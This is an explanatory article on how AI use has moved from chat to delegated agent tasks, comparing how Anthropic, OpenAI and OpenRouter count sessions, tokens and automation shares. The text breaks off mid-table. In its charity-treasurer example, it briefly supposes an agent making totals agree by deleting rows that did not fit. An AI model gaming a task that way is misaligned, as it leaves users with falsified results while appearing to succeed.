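# The shift from chatting with AI to delegating tasks to AI agents

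## Chat, delegation and agents: the basic terms and how use is counted

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. In the first years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people mostly used these models by conversing with them. A person typed a message, the model answered, and the person decided what to do with the answer. Since late 2024, a growing part of AI use has involved handing over a whole task, which the model carries out on a computer by opening files and running programs while the person waits, watches or does something else. According to a 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring report on how people use its Claude models, most Claude use a year earlier was conversation, but sessions now increasingly consist of long-running tasks.

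Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both companies sell the systems they measure. They do not always count the same things, so a figure such as "63% of use" means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

### One request, handled two ways

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity notices that the totals in the monthly donations report do not match the bank statement, and wants someone to "find out why this report's totals are wrong and fix it".

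In a chat app, the treasurer describes the problem and pastes in some rows. The model lists likely causes, including duplicate entries and a sum that stops short of the last row. The treasurer checks the spreadsheet, finds no duplicates, and pastes the formula into the chat. The model finds that the formula adds up rows 2 to 400 while the data runs to row 460, and writes a corrected version, which the treasurer copies into the spreadsheet. The total is closer but still off by £310. The treasurer sends another message, and the model suggests that refunds may have been entered as donations. The treasurer then goes back to the spreadsheet and does a last check against the bank.

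That took perhaps four turns. A turn is one message from a person plus everything the model does before it stops and hands control back to the person. A session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. The treasurer chose what the model could see, copied every suggestion into the report by hand and tested the result.

Now suppose the treasurer gives an agent access to the folder, types the same request once and goes to a meeting. The agent lists the files, opens the report and the bank's export, and runs a short script that adds up the donations. The script's total differs from the report's, so the agent inspects the formula, finds the missing rows and corrects the range. A gap of £310 remains. The agent compares the report with the bank's records line by line, finds two refunds with the wrong sign, corrects them, recalculates, and writes a summary of its changes. All of this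 is one turn. If the agent had stopped to ask which month a refund belongs to, its question would have ended the turn and the treasurer's answer would have started another. The treasurer still has to word the request well and judge the result carefully, because an agent could also have made the totals agree by deleting the rows that did not fit.

The model in this story still only writes text. Software around it does the rest, in a cycle:

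1. The software sends the model the request, together with a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model writes either a reply to the person or a tool call, which is a request to act outside the conversation, such as running code, reading a file or sending a message.
3. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the record of the session and sends the record back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply and stops.

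Models read and write text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In the agent loop, the model rereads the growing record of the session on every pass, so an agent session can use many times the tokens of a chat. Some models also write reasoning tokens, which are text they use to work through a problem before answering.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and cites as compatible the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Delegation means that a person hands over a task to be completed with little further input, and it can happen without an agent. Someone who pastes a letter into a chat window and asks for a translation has delegated the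 translating, though the model may use no tools. A programmer can also use a coding agent without delegating, by dictating each step.

Companies often classify use as conversational or agentic by the product involved. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's own usage data, treat ChatGPT as conversational and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, as agentic. They acknowledge that the line is blurred. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. So some people chat with Codex, and a fair number of ChatGPT turns involve searching the web or running code.

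A surface is the product through which a person reaches a model. Surfaces include chat apps; terminal agents, which a user starts by typing commands in a text window; desktop agents, which work on the files and programs of a personal computer; cloud agents, which run on a company's servers; and the API, through which developers' own software sends requests to a model. The surface affects how much people delegate. In Anthropic's Index data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt.

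### The products that made delegation possible

Tool use is older than the current wave of agents, but Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, date the turning point to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that worked through a problem in several steps before it answered. Long tasks need something like this, because a model that cannot detect that its first idea failed will not get far unless a person points out the failure. The main dates for the products that followed come from Johnston and colleagues and from Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

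- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases a preview of o1. The full version follows on 5 December.
- February 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Code as a command-line tool.
- April 2025: OpenAI releases Codex, at first with limited scope and only on the command line.
- October 2025: Anthropic brings out a web release aimed at consumers.
- 2026: Both companies release desktop agent apps. Anthropic's Cowork is on offer by mid-February.

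Most office workers avoid tools that require a command line, and each later release made this less of an obstacle. Axios describes Claude Code and Cowork as the first agentic tools to attract large numbers of people who do not code.

### Why the delegated share has no single value

It is hard to say what percentage of AI use is now delegated, because "use" has no natural unit. The size of an agent session relative to a chat varies widely depending on what one measures.

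On a hypothetical day, 40 people use AI for 95 short chats and 5 agent sessions, and four of them run the agents. Each chat takes four minutes of a person's time, and the model runs for half a minute, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 500. Each agent session runs for 15 minutes and takes 10 minutes of a person's attention, and the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000.

| Unit | Chat | Agent | Delegated share |
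|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| People | 36 only chatted | 4 ran an agent | 10% |
| Minutes of people's time | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| Minutes the model ran | 47.5 | 75 | 61% |
| Output tokens | 47,500 | 100,000 | 68% |
| Input and output tokens | 190,000 | 2,600,000 | 93% |

Every row describes the same day. The figures are made up, but the agent's output is not far from realistic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with some 2,400 words of output in each, or roughly 13,000 tokens in total.

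The rows also respond differently to change. If one of the four leaves an agent running overnight and it writes another 200,000 tokens, the delegated share of sessions rises only from 5% to 6%. The delegated share of output tokens rises from 68% to 86%, though nobody new has started delegating. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people have changed their habits, although they track where the computing goes well.

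The same gap appears in real data on Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of personal-account users active on either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens. In business and enterprise accounts, the figures were 17.3% of users and 63.3% of output tokens. Codex's share of organisational use could therefore be accurately reported as less than one fifth or nearly two thirds, depending on whether users or output tokens are counted.

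The measured share of use also depends on how engineers are averaged. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex wrote 26.8% of the average user's output tokens, but 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens pooled. The pooled figure is higher because a few heavy users produce most of the tokens, whereas the average counts every engineer equally, including the many who never opened Codex. The 26.8% figure better describes a typical engineer, although it too combines people who have switched almost entirely to Codex with people who have not started using it.

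These shares also cover only one company's products. An engineer who asks ChatGPT questions and delegates coding to Claude Code appears in OpenAI's data as someone who only chats.

### What the main sources count

Anthropic's Economic Index mostly counts conversations. Counting this way gives a two-line translation the same weight as a three-hour project. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about transcripts from its chat app and API from November 2025. The Index also sorts conversations by how much the person leaves to the model. But The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that its "automation" category relates only loosely to agents, which that data did not track separately.

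Anthropic's autonomy study uses smaller units. In Claude Code it times each turn, from when the model starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. On the API it analyses single tool calls, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions. Counting tool calls gives more weight to work with many steps. A coding agent that edits forty files adds dozens of calls to the sample, compared with one call for an agent that sends a single reminder. The study's finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls therefore does not mean that half of all agents are writing software.

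The study of expertise in Claude Code counts sessions, about 400,000 of them from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Aubakirova and colleagues count tokens using data from OpenRouter. It is a router, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, so its data cover traffic across them. The records they used give timing, model and token counts, but not the text of the requests. Unless they note otherwise, their volumes add prompt tokens (the model's input) to completion tokens (its output, including reasoning). Johnston and colleagues use only output tokens for their main comparison. The last two rows of the table of invented figures show how much results can differ between these two methods, and percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

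Hours are the newest unit and perhaps the easiest to misread. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hours of interactive agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. An employee can reach such a ratio by running several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues also measure running time. They leave out gaps of more than 30 minutes, which mostly mean that the agent is waiting for its user, and they add overlapping turns together, so one person's total for a day can exceed 24 hours. Running time doesn't measure how much work was done, because a more capable model may finish the same job sooner, as Anthropic's autonomy study notes. Johnston and colleagues separately estimate a task's size by how long an experienced person would need to do it without AI, so an agent may finish an "eight-hour task" in far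 less than eight hours.

Several of these counts omit some of the most thoroughly delegated work. When a scheduled script starts an agent overnight, nobody is there to approve or interrupt anything. The expertise study excludes such non-interactive use, although it reports that this use makes up a substantial share of activity, and Johnston and colleagues exclude it from their running hours. If the script sends its requests through OpenRouter, the router's totals include the tokens but don't show that no person was present.

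## Delegated and collaborative conversations with Claude and ChatGPT since 2024

Since the first edition of its Economic Index in February 2025, Anthropic has estimated how much its chat users delegate. It classified 41% of chat conversations as automation in December 2024, 49% in August 2025 and 44% in February 2026. These changes are small compared with the growth of coding agents, partly because the chat figures exclude Claude Code. The figures also depend on how Anthropic defined automation and which model classified the conversations.

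### How a model sorts conversations into five patterns

Anthropic's researchers do not read the conversations they count. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, set out the method for the first report. They used Clio, a tool in which a Claude model answers set questions about each conversation and the researchers see only totals. Their sample was a million conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app. For each conversation, the model did three things:

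1. It checked whether the conversation had anything to do with an occupational task. Many personal conversations pass this test, because planning a holiday resembles the work of a travel agent.
2. It matched the conversation to the closest of nearly 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.
3. It chose which of five patterns best described how the person and Claude worked together.

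Clio then added up the labels, leaving out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. The five patterns fall into two groups.

| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task and takes the result | Asks Claude to put a technical document into a given format | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Reports what happened so that Claude can try again | Pastes in a script that fails, then the next error message | Automation |
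| Task iteration | Works on something with Claude over several rounds | Asks for a marketing strategy, then asks for concrete metrics in it | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the person's own work | Asks whether a database query is right and how to improve it | Augmentation |

In the first sample, most directive conversations involved writing, including business emails, and some were schoolwork such as geometry problems. The vast majority of feedback loops were about code. Validation was the smallest group, and nearly all of it was about translations.

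Handa and colleagues checked the labels on 150 conversations by hand and agreed with the model's choice in 90.7% of them. They could only read conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and these may not be typical. An error rate of about 9% is larger than most of the changes in the series. If the same model made the same mistakes every time, the errors would largely cancel out in comparisons between samples, but Anthropic has changed the model between reports. Random sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point for a million conversations.

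The two groups only loosely match the everyday meanings of delegation and collaboration. If someone asks what a tax code means, reads the answer and leaves, the conversation counts as learning, and therefore as augmentation, even though there was no back-and-forth. A conversation in which Claude drafts a letter in one go counts as directive even if the user then spends an hour rewriting the letter in a word processor, because the classifier processes only the chat. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the true share of augmentation may be higher for this reason.

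Automation also differs from autonomy, which is how much Claude decides. Anthropic's example is translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions.

### Whether a feedback loop counts as automation

Feedback loops arguably count as automation because the person does very little of the work. A programmer who pastes error messages into a chat is carrying information from a computer to the model. A coding agent can run the script and read the errors itself, so the same debugging job may need only one request. But the person in the chat is present for every round, decides when to stop, and may notice that the fixes are making things worse, so it is hard to describe ten rounds of this as handing over a task with little further input.

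Anthropic's definition has also loosened. Handa and colleagues described the pattern as completing a task guided by feedback from the environment, such as error messages. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, defined it as users automating tasks and giving Claude feedback as needed. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used the example of someone who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual version. This closely resembles the marketing strategy example in the table above, which counts as task iteration and is therefore classed as collaborative rather than delegated.

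Whether feedback loops count as automation or augmentation can change which group is larger. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), a study of which job skills language models can perform, uses Anthropic's task-level data but counts feedback loops as augmentation. It reports 78.7% augmentation, including 32.5 percentage points from feedback loops. Anthropic's own grouping would give 46.2% augmentation and 53.8% automation. Feedback loops make up a much larger share here than in Anthropic's counts of conversations, probably because the study averages over tasks, which gives rare tasks as much weight as common ones.

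Another outside paper, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), keeps Anthropic's grouping but labels each task as either automation or augmentation, whichever has the larger share. One task in its data counts as augmentation because its split is 48.2% augmentation and 47.9% automation. Feedback loops make up about half of that task's automation share, so counting them as augmentation would change the split to 73% augmentation and 23% automation.

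The grouping also affects estimates of which jobs AI is likely to change. When Anthropic measures how exposed each occupation is to AI, it gives full weight to fully automated uses and half weight to augmentative ones.

### The series from December 2024 to June 2026

The table shows the chat figures from five reports, with business API traffic in its own column. The rows add up to slightly less than 100% because some conversations fit none of the five patterns.

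| Report | Chat sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive alone | API automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 million, 16–23 December 2024 | 57%, later restated as 56% | 43%, later restated as 41% | 27% | Not covered |
| September 2025 | 1 million, 4–11 August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| January 2026 | 1 million, 13–20 November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | 1 million, 5–12 February 2026 | 53% | 44% | About 33% | Sharply lower, no figure in the main text |
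| June 2026 | Continuous sampling in spring 2026 | No overall figure | No overall figure | No overall figure | No overall figure |

The original 57% and 43% add up to 100%, so the first report probably excluded unclassified conversations. Later reports date this sample to January 2025, but the conversations behind the pattern figures come from December. The table omits a report that Anthropic published in March 2025. Augmentation was still more common then, since Appel and colleagues describe their August sample as the first in which automation was more common.

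Anthropic describes the rise in augmentation for February 2026 only as slight. The percentages in the table come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an unofficial summary. PPC Land, a marketing news site, also gives 53% for augmentation. The directive figure is an estimate based on a calculation by the blog Stacked Stories, which used Anthropic's released data and found a rise of 5.8 percentage points between the first release and the March 2026 release.

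The same calculation breaks down the modest overall change by pattern. Learning stayed at about 22% of conversations, and validation grew from 2.7% to 4.9%. Feedback loops lost 2.8 points, and task iteration fell from an implied 31% or so to 25.6%. Together, these last two patterns, in which a person and Claude go back and forth over a piece of work, fell from about 45% of conversations to about 37%. This fall is better evidence of a move towards delegation within chat than the automation share is, because it does not depend on how feedback loops are grouped. Changes in the classifier could still account for some of it.

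### The 2025 peak and the reversal

Between December 2024 and August 2025, the share of directive conversations rose by 12 percentage points, mainly replacing task iteration and learning. Appel and colleagues suggest that better models needed fewer corrections because they got more right on the first attempt, or that people had become more confident in delegating whole tasks. They add that the mix of users may have changed.

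The coding data fit the first explanation. Requests to create new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of use, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The directive share also rose across many occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks does not explain the increase.

However, part of the rise came from a change of classifier. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the August conversations, whereas Sonnet 3.7 had classified the sample for the March 2025 report. When Appel and colleagues ran the August data through the older model, directive use still rose significantly, but the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. At 45%, automation could exceed augmentation only if more than 10% of conversations fitted none of the patterns, and only 3.9% did in August. Counting feedback loops as augmentation instead of automation has an even larger effect, giving about 57% augmentation and 39% automation.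 The finding that automation had overtaken augmentation therefore depends on both the newer classifier and Anthropic's decision to count feedback loops as automation.

By November the directive share had fallen back to 32%, and augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic found that the change was broad-based and came mainly from more task iteration. It suggests that new features may have encouraged people to work with Claude over several rounds. These included file creation, memory that carries over between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise Claude for particular workflows. This explanation is plausible, since a person who gets a spreadsheet from a chat may well ask for changes to it, but Anthropic does not test it.

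The classifier changed again between those two samples, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such changes usually have a modest effect, but rerunning the August data had moved the automation share by four points, as much as the entire drop between August and November.

Each sample also covers a single week, and chat use varies with the time of year. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations. Anthropic found that it fell 12 points in countries where most students were on break and 5 points where the term was under way. Weeks in early August and mid-November could differ for similar reasons.

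The sampled accounts have also changed. The first sample covered free and Pro accounts, and by November 2025 the data also included Max, a more expensive plan. Coding and other computer tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Anthropic says coding has been moving to the API, and its API figures include Claude Code. This move could have lowered or raised the share of delegated conversations on Claude.ai, depending on whether the coding that left was more or less delegated than what remained.

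The February 2026 sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, which brought in many first-time users. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total. The automation share fell by one percentage point, even though newer users tend to delegate more than established ones.

Stacked Stories interprets the reversal as organisations pulling back from aggressive automation. The data cannot support this, because the chat samples cover individual plans and the first one excluded business accounts. Anthropic believes that the underlying trend is still towards automation and that the August figure overstated its speed. The later numbers are consistent with that, but a rise of three points over 14 months, during which the classifier changed at least twice, is weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

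### Business traffic through the API

Automation is much more common in API traffic than in chat. In November 2025, Anthropic classified about three-quarters of API traffic as automation. Directive use alone made up 64%, twice the share in chat. Typical uses included writing sales emails, categorizing messages and processing invoices.

Some of the gap may come from how Anthropic collects the data. Anthropic classifies whole chat conversations, but each API record contains only one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. If a customer asks a company's chatbot for a refund and then argues about the amount, the record of the first request may not include the argument, so the request can look like complete delegation. The API figure therefore probably overstates one-shot delegation somewhat, although some API use, such as software that labels thousands of emails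 overnight, is clearly automation.

A high automation share does not mean the work was done well. Claude rated its own work as successful in 49% of API records, compared with 67% of chat conversations. Anthropic suggests that chat users may do better because they can clarify what they want and correct the model as they go.

Anthropic reported that automation in API traffic "decreased sharply" in the February 2026 data. PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified, but Anthropic gives no such explanation in its main text. Claude Code may be part of the reason, since it had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic by then and splits a coding job into many smaller calls. A call from the middle of a job can contain earlier attempts, test results and corrections, so a classifier might well label it as iteration.

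An earlier Anthropic study of 500,000 coding interactions, reposted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation. If whole conversations with a coding agent are classified as automation but the individual API calls within them are not, the API automation share can fall even as people delegate more. Anthropic has not published the breakdown needed to check this.

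### Why the June 2026 release does not extend the series

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and combined chat with Cowork in a category called "Claude conversations" to keep pace with the growth of long agent sessions. An automation share for this category would not be comparable with the earlier chat figures even if the classifier had stayed the same, because people use Cowork mainly to delegate tasks.

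The June edition uses an automation share for a different purpose, to compare people who delegate a lot with people who delegate little. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to up to 20 of each person's recent sessions in chat, Cowork and Claude Code, then calculated the share of those sessions that were directive or a feedback loop. The respondents were Claude users who chose to answer a survey and had at least five sessions in the period, so their sessions are not a random sample of conversations.

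For conversations in general, the June edition puts more emphasis on what Claude produced and how much it decided for itself. A classifier rates this autonomy from 1 to 5, and the two previous editions also included the rating. According to Business Data Solutions, the average for chat rose only from 3.38 in November 2025 to 3.41 in February 2026, while the automation share fell by a point. Anthropic found higher autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for most kinds of output. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update.

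### Asking, doing and expressing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's main study of chat use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), used models to sort messages from consumer accounts into three kinds, based on what the person wanted. Asking means seeking information or advice. Doing means requesting an output, such as text or code. Expressing means doing neither, as in a greeting or a remark about how someone feels. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Asking was growing faster than doing.

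The two schemes classify conversations by different criteria, so this finding does not necessarily contradict what Anthropic found in the summer of 2025, though it may look like the opposite. The table below shows roughly how each scheme would classify the same requests.

| What the person writes | Anthropic's scheme | OpenAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Translate this letter into Polish" | Directive, so automation | Doing |
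| "Write a cover letter", then "mention that I speak Spanish" | Task iteration or feedback loop | Doing, twice |
| "How does a fixed-rate mortgage work?" | Learning, so augmentation | Asking |
| "I've had an awful day" | Possibly none of the five | Expressing |

Doing therefore covers both delegated and collaborative work. A person who writes an essay with ChatGPT over 20 rounds can add as many as 20 messages to the doing total, despite delegating much less than someone who requests the whole essay at once. Asking is closest to Anthropic's learning pattern, which accounted for only about 22% of Claude conversations. The gap exists partly because OpenAI counted messages, while Anthropic counts conversations. Anthropic's first report also excluded conversations unrelated to occupational tasks, which would remove some casual questions.

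The growth of asking does not show that people were delegating less of their work to ChatGPT. Over roughly the year to mid-2025, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Doing made up about 56% of work-related messages, so an increase in personal use would raise the share of asking even if people kept sending the same work requests.

Johnston and colleagues measure delegation by product rather than by this three-way split, so a ChatGPT user who delegates a whole report still counts as conversational.

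## Reasoning tokens, longer prompts and tool calls in router traffic

Chat data leave out most of the software that developers build on models, some of which sends its requests through OpenRouter. OpenRouter identifies a customer's software by a code called an API key. Keys it labels as agentic accounted for 76% of the tokens on its platform in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Anthropic's chat figures changed far less over a similar period. But most of an agent's tokens are earlier text that its software resends to the model at every step, so token counts can rise much faster than the number of tasks people delegate.

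### What the OpenRouter study could and could not see

Aubakirova and colleagues published their study of this traffic in December 2025. Two of the five authors are at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the other three are at OpenRouter. They analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from billions of requests, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. Each request is one call to a model, so an agent that takes 20 steps makes 20 requests. The study does not group these requests by task.

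Besides the time, model and token counts, each record gave the speed of the response and whether the request involved tool calling. Without the text, the researchers could not check whether a person or a program had written a request, or whether the result was any good. They inferred agent use from indirect signs, mainly these two:

- **Reasoning models.** The researchers counted every token that passed through a model built for reasoning. A one-line translation by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counts in full, even if few of its tokens are reasoning tokens.
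- **Tool calls.** When a model stops writing, the record includes a reason for stopping. The researchers counted the tokens in requests that stopped because the model had asked for a tool. This leaves out requests that offered tools the model did not use. It also leaves out the last step of an agent's run, which normally ends in an ordinary reply.

OpenRouter labels topics in a separate process, passing about 0.25% of prompts and replies through a Google text classifier that processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, the sample covers only customers who agreed to share data in return for lower prices. The topic labels are consistent from May 2025 onward.

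### The trends up to November 2025

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens going through reasoning models | Negligible in early 2025 | Over 50% |
| Average prompt | About 1,500 tokens | Over 6,000 tokens |
| Average completion | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens |
| Average prompt and completion together | Under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 | Over 5,400 tokens |
| Share of tokens in requests that end in a tool call | No figure | No figure, but rising |
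| Programming's share of tokens | About 11% in early 2025 | Over 50% |

The rise of reasoning models is the largest of these changes, but part of it probably happened without any change in how people used AI. The leading models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, were reasoning models. A developer who replaced an older model with one of these moved all of their traffic into the reasoning category, even if their customers kept asking the same questions. Aubakirova and colleagues also see a growing preference for models that can follow several steps of logic and support agents. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, but their view has some support because the reasoning model with the most traffic in late 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, is meant for coding.

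The average completion nearly tripled in length, mostly because of reasoning tokens, so the part a person would read probably grew much less. Even after this growth, the average completion was about one fifteenth as long as the average prompt.

Prompts have clearly grown, but "about four times longer" is a rough figure. The text dates the fourfold rise to the past year, while a chart caption dates it to the period since early 2024. An average prompt of over 6,000 tokens is also inconsistent with an average of about 5,400 for prompt and completion together, unless the two averages cover different periods or requests.

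The study describes a consistent rise in tool calls through 2025, apart from a spike in May that came largely from one big account. The share of requests to Anthropic's models that ended in a tool call rose from under 5% to over 25% in 12 months, according to SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents*, an article about a talk by OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark. Clark, who is also one of the study's authors, argues that this traffic is broadly representative of how people use AI worldwide. That seems doubtful, since programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens that Anthropic's models handled on OpenRouter.

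The evidence in Aubakirova and colleagues' study does not establish their conclusion that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop. They report no medians, only averages and shares of tokens, which a minority of very long requests can push up. OpenRouter's later labels also put agentic keys at only 8% of tokens in October 2025, within the study period. Some agent traffic would have come through keys with mixed use, but an 8% share is still far from making agent requests typical.

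### How much of the growth came from programming

Programming accounts for most of the growth in prompt length. Coding requests routinely contained more than 20,000 input tokens and were three to four times as long as general ones, while the length of prompts in other categories changed little after topic labels became available. Platform-wide averages are therefore a poor guide to how people use AI to write letters or plan holidays.

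Coding can account for over half of the tokens with a much smaller share of the requests. If coding requests are three to four times as long as other requests, they make up half of all tokens when they are only 20% to 25% of requests.

The average prompt could have grown because coding requests got longer or because they made up a larger share of all requests. As a rough estimate, if coding requests had always been 3.5 times as long as others, a rise in programming from 11% to 50% of tokens would have made the average request about 40% longer. The actual increase was fourfold, so most of the growth must have come from requests that became longer, either in coding or in other categories before the labels began.

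The study dates the 11% programming share to early 2025, although consistent labels began only in May. The classifier may also overcount programming in agent traffic. An agent's prompt usually opens with standing instructions from the developer, which can easily fill the first 1,000 characters. If a coding agent drafts a letter to a customer, the request may still count as programming.

### Why an agent loop multiplies tokens

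A short formula shows how quickly the input adds up when an agent's software resends the whole record of the session at every step.

Let C be the number of tokens in the first request. This includes the person's instructions, but also the developer's standing instructions and a description of every tool on offer. In SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, this baggage is part of the reason that an agent's turn is so much heavier than a person's turn in a chat. Let d be the number of tokens that each step adds, which is the model's tool call plus whatever the tool returns. The first step sends C tokens, the second sends C + d, the third sends C + 2d, and step n sends C + (n − 1)d. Adding these up gives:

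Total input = nC + d·n(n − 1)/2

With C = 5,000, d = 1,000 and n = 20, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 190,000, so one request from a person leads to 290,000 input tokens, or more than 200,000 words.

Chats follow the same formula, because a chat app also resends the earlier messages. A four-turn chat that starts at 200 tokens and adds 500 each turn uses 3,800 input tokens in total. The agent's run uses 76 times as many, with one human message instead of four.

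The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the run to 40 steps more than triples the total, to 980,000 tokens. If a better model finishes the same job in 10 steps, the total falls by two-thirds, to 95,000, even though the person has delegated the same amount of work.

Real runs are less regular than this. Opening a long file can add far more than 1,000 tokens in one step, and some agents summarise or drop the older parts of the record to keep it short.

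The formula also helps explain the long prompts in the OpenRouter study. The average prompt across the 20 requests in the example is 14,500 tokens, so more agent traffic on a platform will raise its average prompt length. People also raise the average when they paste in long documents or continue a roleplay conversation for weeks, since every new message includes the story so far. Prompt length is therefore weak evidence of delegation unless tool calls rise with it.

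### How caching cuts the cost

With caching, the provider stores its work on the opening part of a prompt. If the next request begins with the same text, the provider reuses that work and charges less. The repeated text is still part of the prompt, so it counts towards the total.

In the 20-step example, only 24,000 of the 290,000 input tokens are new, made up of the first 5,000 plus 19 additions of 1,000. The other 92% are repeats. Actual traffic is similar. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), cached prompt tokens made up just under 90% of all agentic tokens in September 2026, while output and reasoning together made up around 1%. In people's own traffic, new prompt text was still the majority, and output and reasoning made up around 12%.

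The cached share of agentic tokens was closer to 60% in January. Much of the increase since then came from providers getting better at caching, since the median provider cached 44% of agentic prompt tokens in January and 85% in September. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that agents started repeating themselves more.

The table uses Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet 5, which are $2 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The calculation assumes that the model writes 200 tokens per step, every repeated token comes from the cache, and storing text costs nothing extra, although some providers charge for it.

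| Steps | Input tokens | Repeated share | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0% | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 10 | 95,000 | 85% | $0.21 | $0.06 |
| 20 | 290,000 | 92% | $0.62 | $0.14 |
| 40 | 980,000 | 96% | $2.04 | $0.36 |
| 100 | 5,450,000 | 98% | $11.10 | $1.48 |

OpenRouter's calculation for a typical mix of agentic tokens gives a similar saving, with a million tokens costing about $0.51 instead of $2.08. Cached tokens make up about a third of the $0.51. Their share grows with the length of the run, reaching 72% of the cost in the 100-step row. In the blog post *Watch out for cache read costs*, the developer Alderson expects cached tokens to become the main cost to watch, which is plausible for long-running agents.

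Caching may also raise the token count indirectly, because people can afford longer runs when repeated text is cheap. Aubakirova and colleagues saw some evidence of this with low-priced models, whose users used longer contexts and ran more iterations.

### OpenRouter's figures for 2026

Since the study, OpenRouter has started to estimate agent use more directly. Each month it labels every API key as agentic, human or mixed, based on signals such as how often the key's requests call tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly one request follows another. The results changed quickly over the following year:

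- **October 2025:** Agentic keys account for 8% of tokens.
- **6 February 2026:** Agents use more tokens than humans for the first time.
- **August 2026:** Agents use nearly five times as many tokens as humans, and about 14 times as many as they did in February. These figures come from an a16z newsletter, by way of PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026).
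- **Late September 2026:** The ratio reaches about seven to one.
- **October 2026:** Agentic keys account for 76% of 790 trillion tokens. The platform's total is nearly 25 times what it was in January.

OpenRouter's traffic kept growing in November. The platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The entire 2025 study covered about half that many.

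These numbers do not extend any series in the 2025 study, which did not label keys. The labels are also coarse, because all of a key's tokens go into one category. If a company adds an agent to an app that people also chat with, its key may move from human to mixed or agentic, and the chat tokens would be reclassified too. A script that sorts thousands of emails, one request each, might be labelled agentic because its requests arrive quickly, even though it never runs a loop. A key can belong to one hobbyist or to an app with a million users, so the labels don't measure how many people use agents.

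On OpenRouter, at least, human use also grew during this period, so agents did not replace conversation. Agent and human use were about equal in early February. If agent use then grew 14-fold and ended up five times as large as human use, human use must have grown almost threefold.

### Token growth as evidence of delegation

The seven-to-one ratio depends heavily on counting repeated text. For every 100 tokens that human keys used in September, agentic keys used about 700. Applying OpenRouter's percentages to those amounts gives a rough breakdown:

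| Tokens counted | Human keys | Agentic keys |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100 | About 700 |
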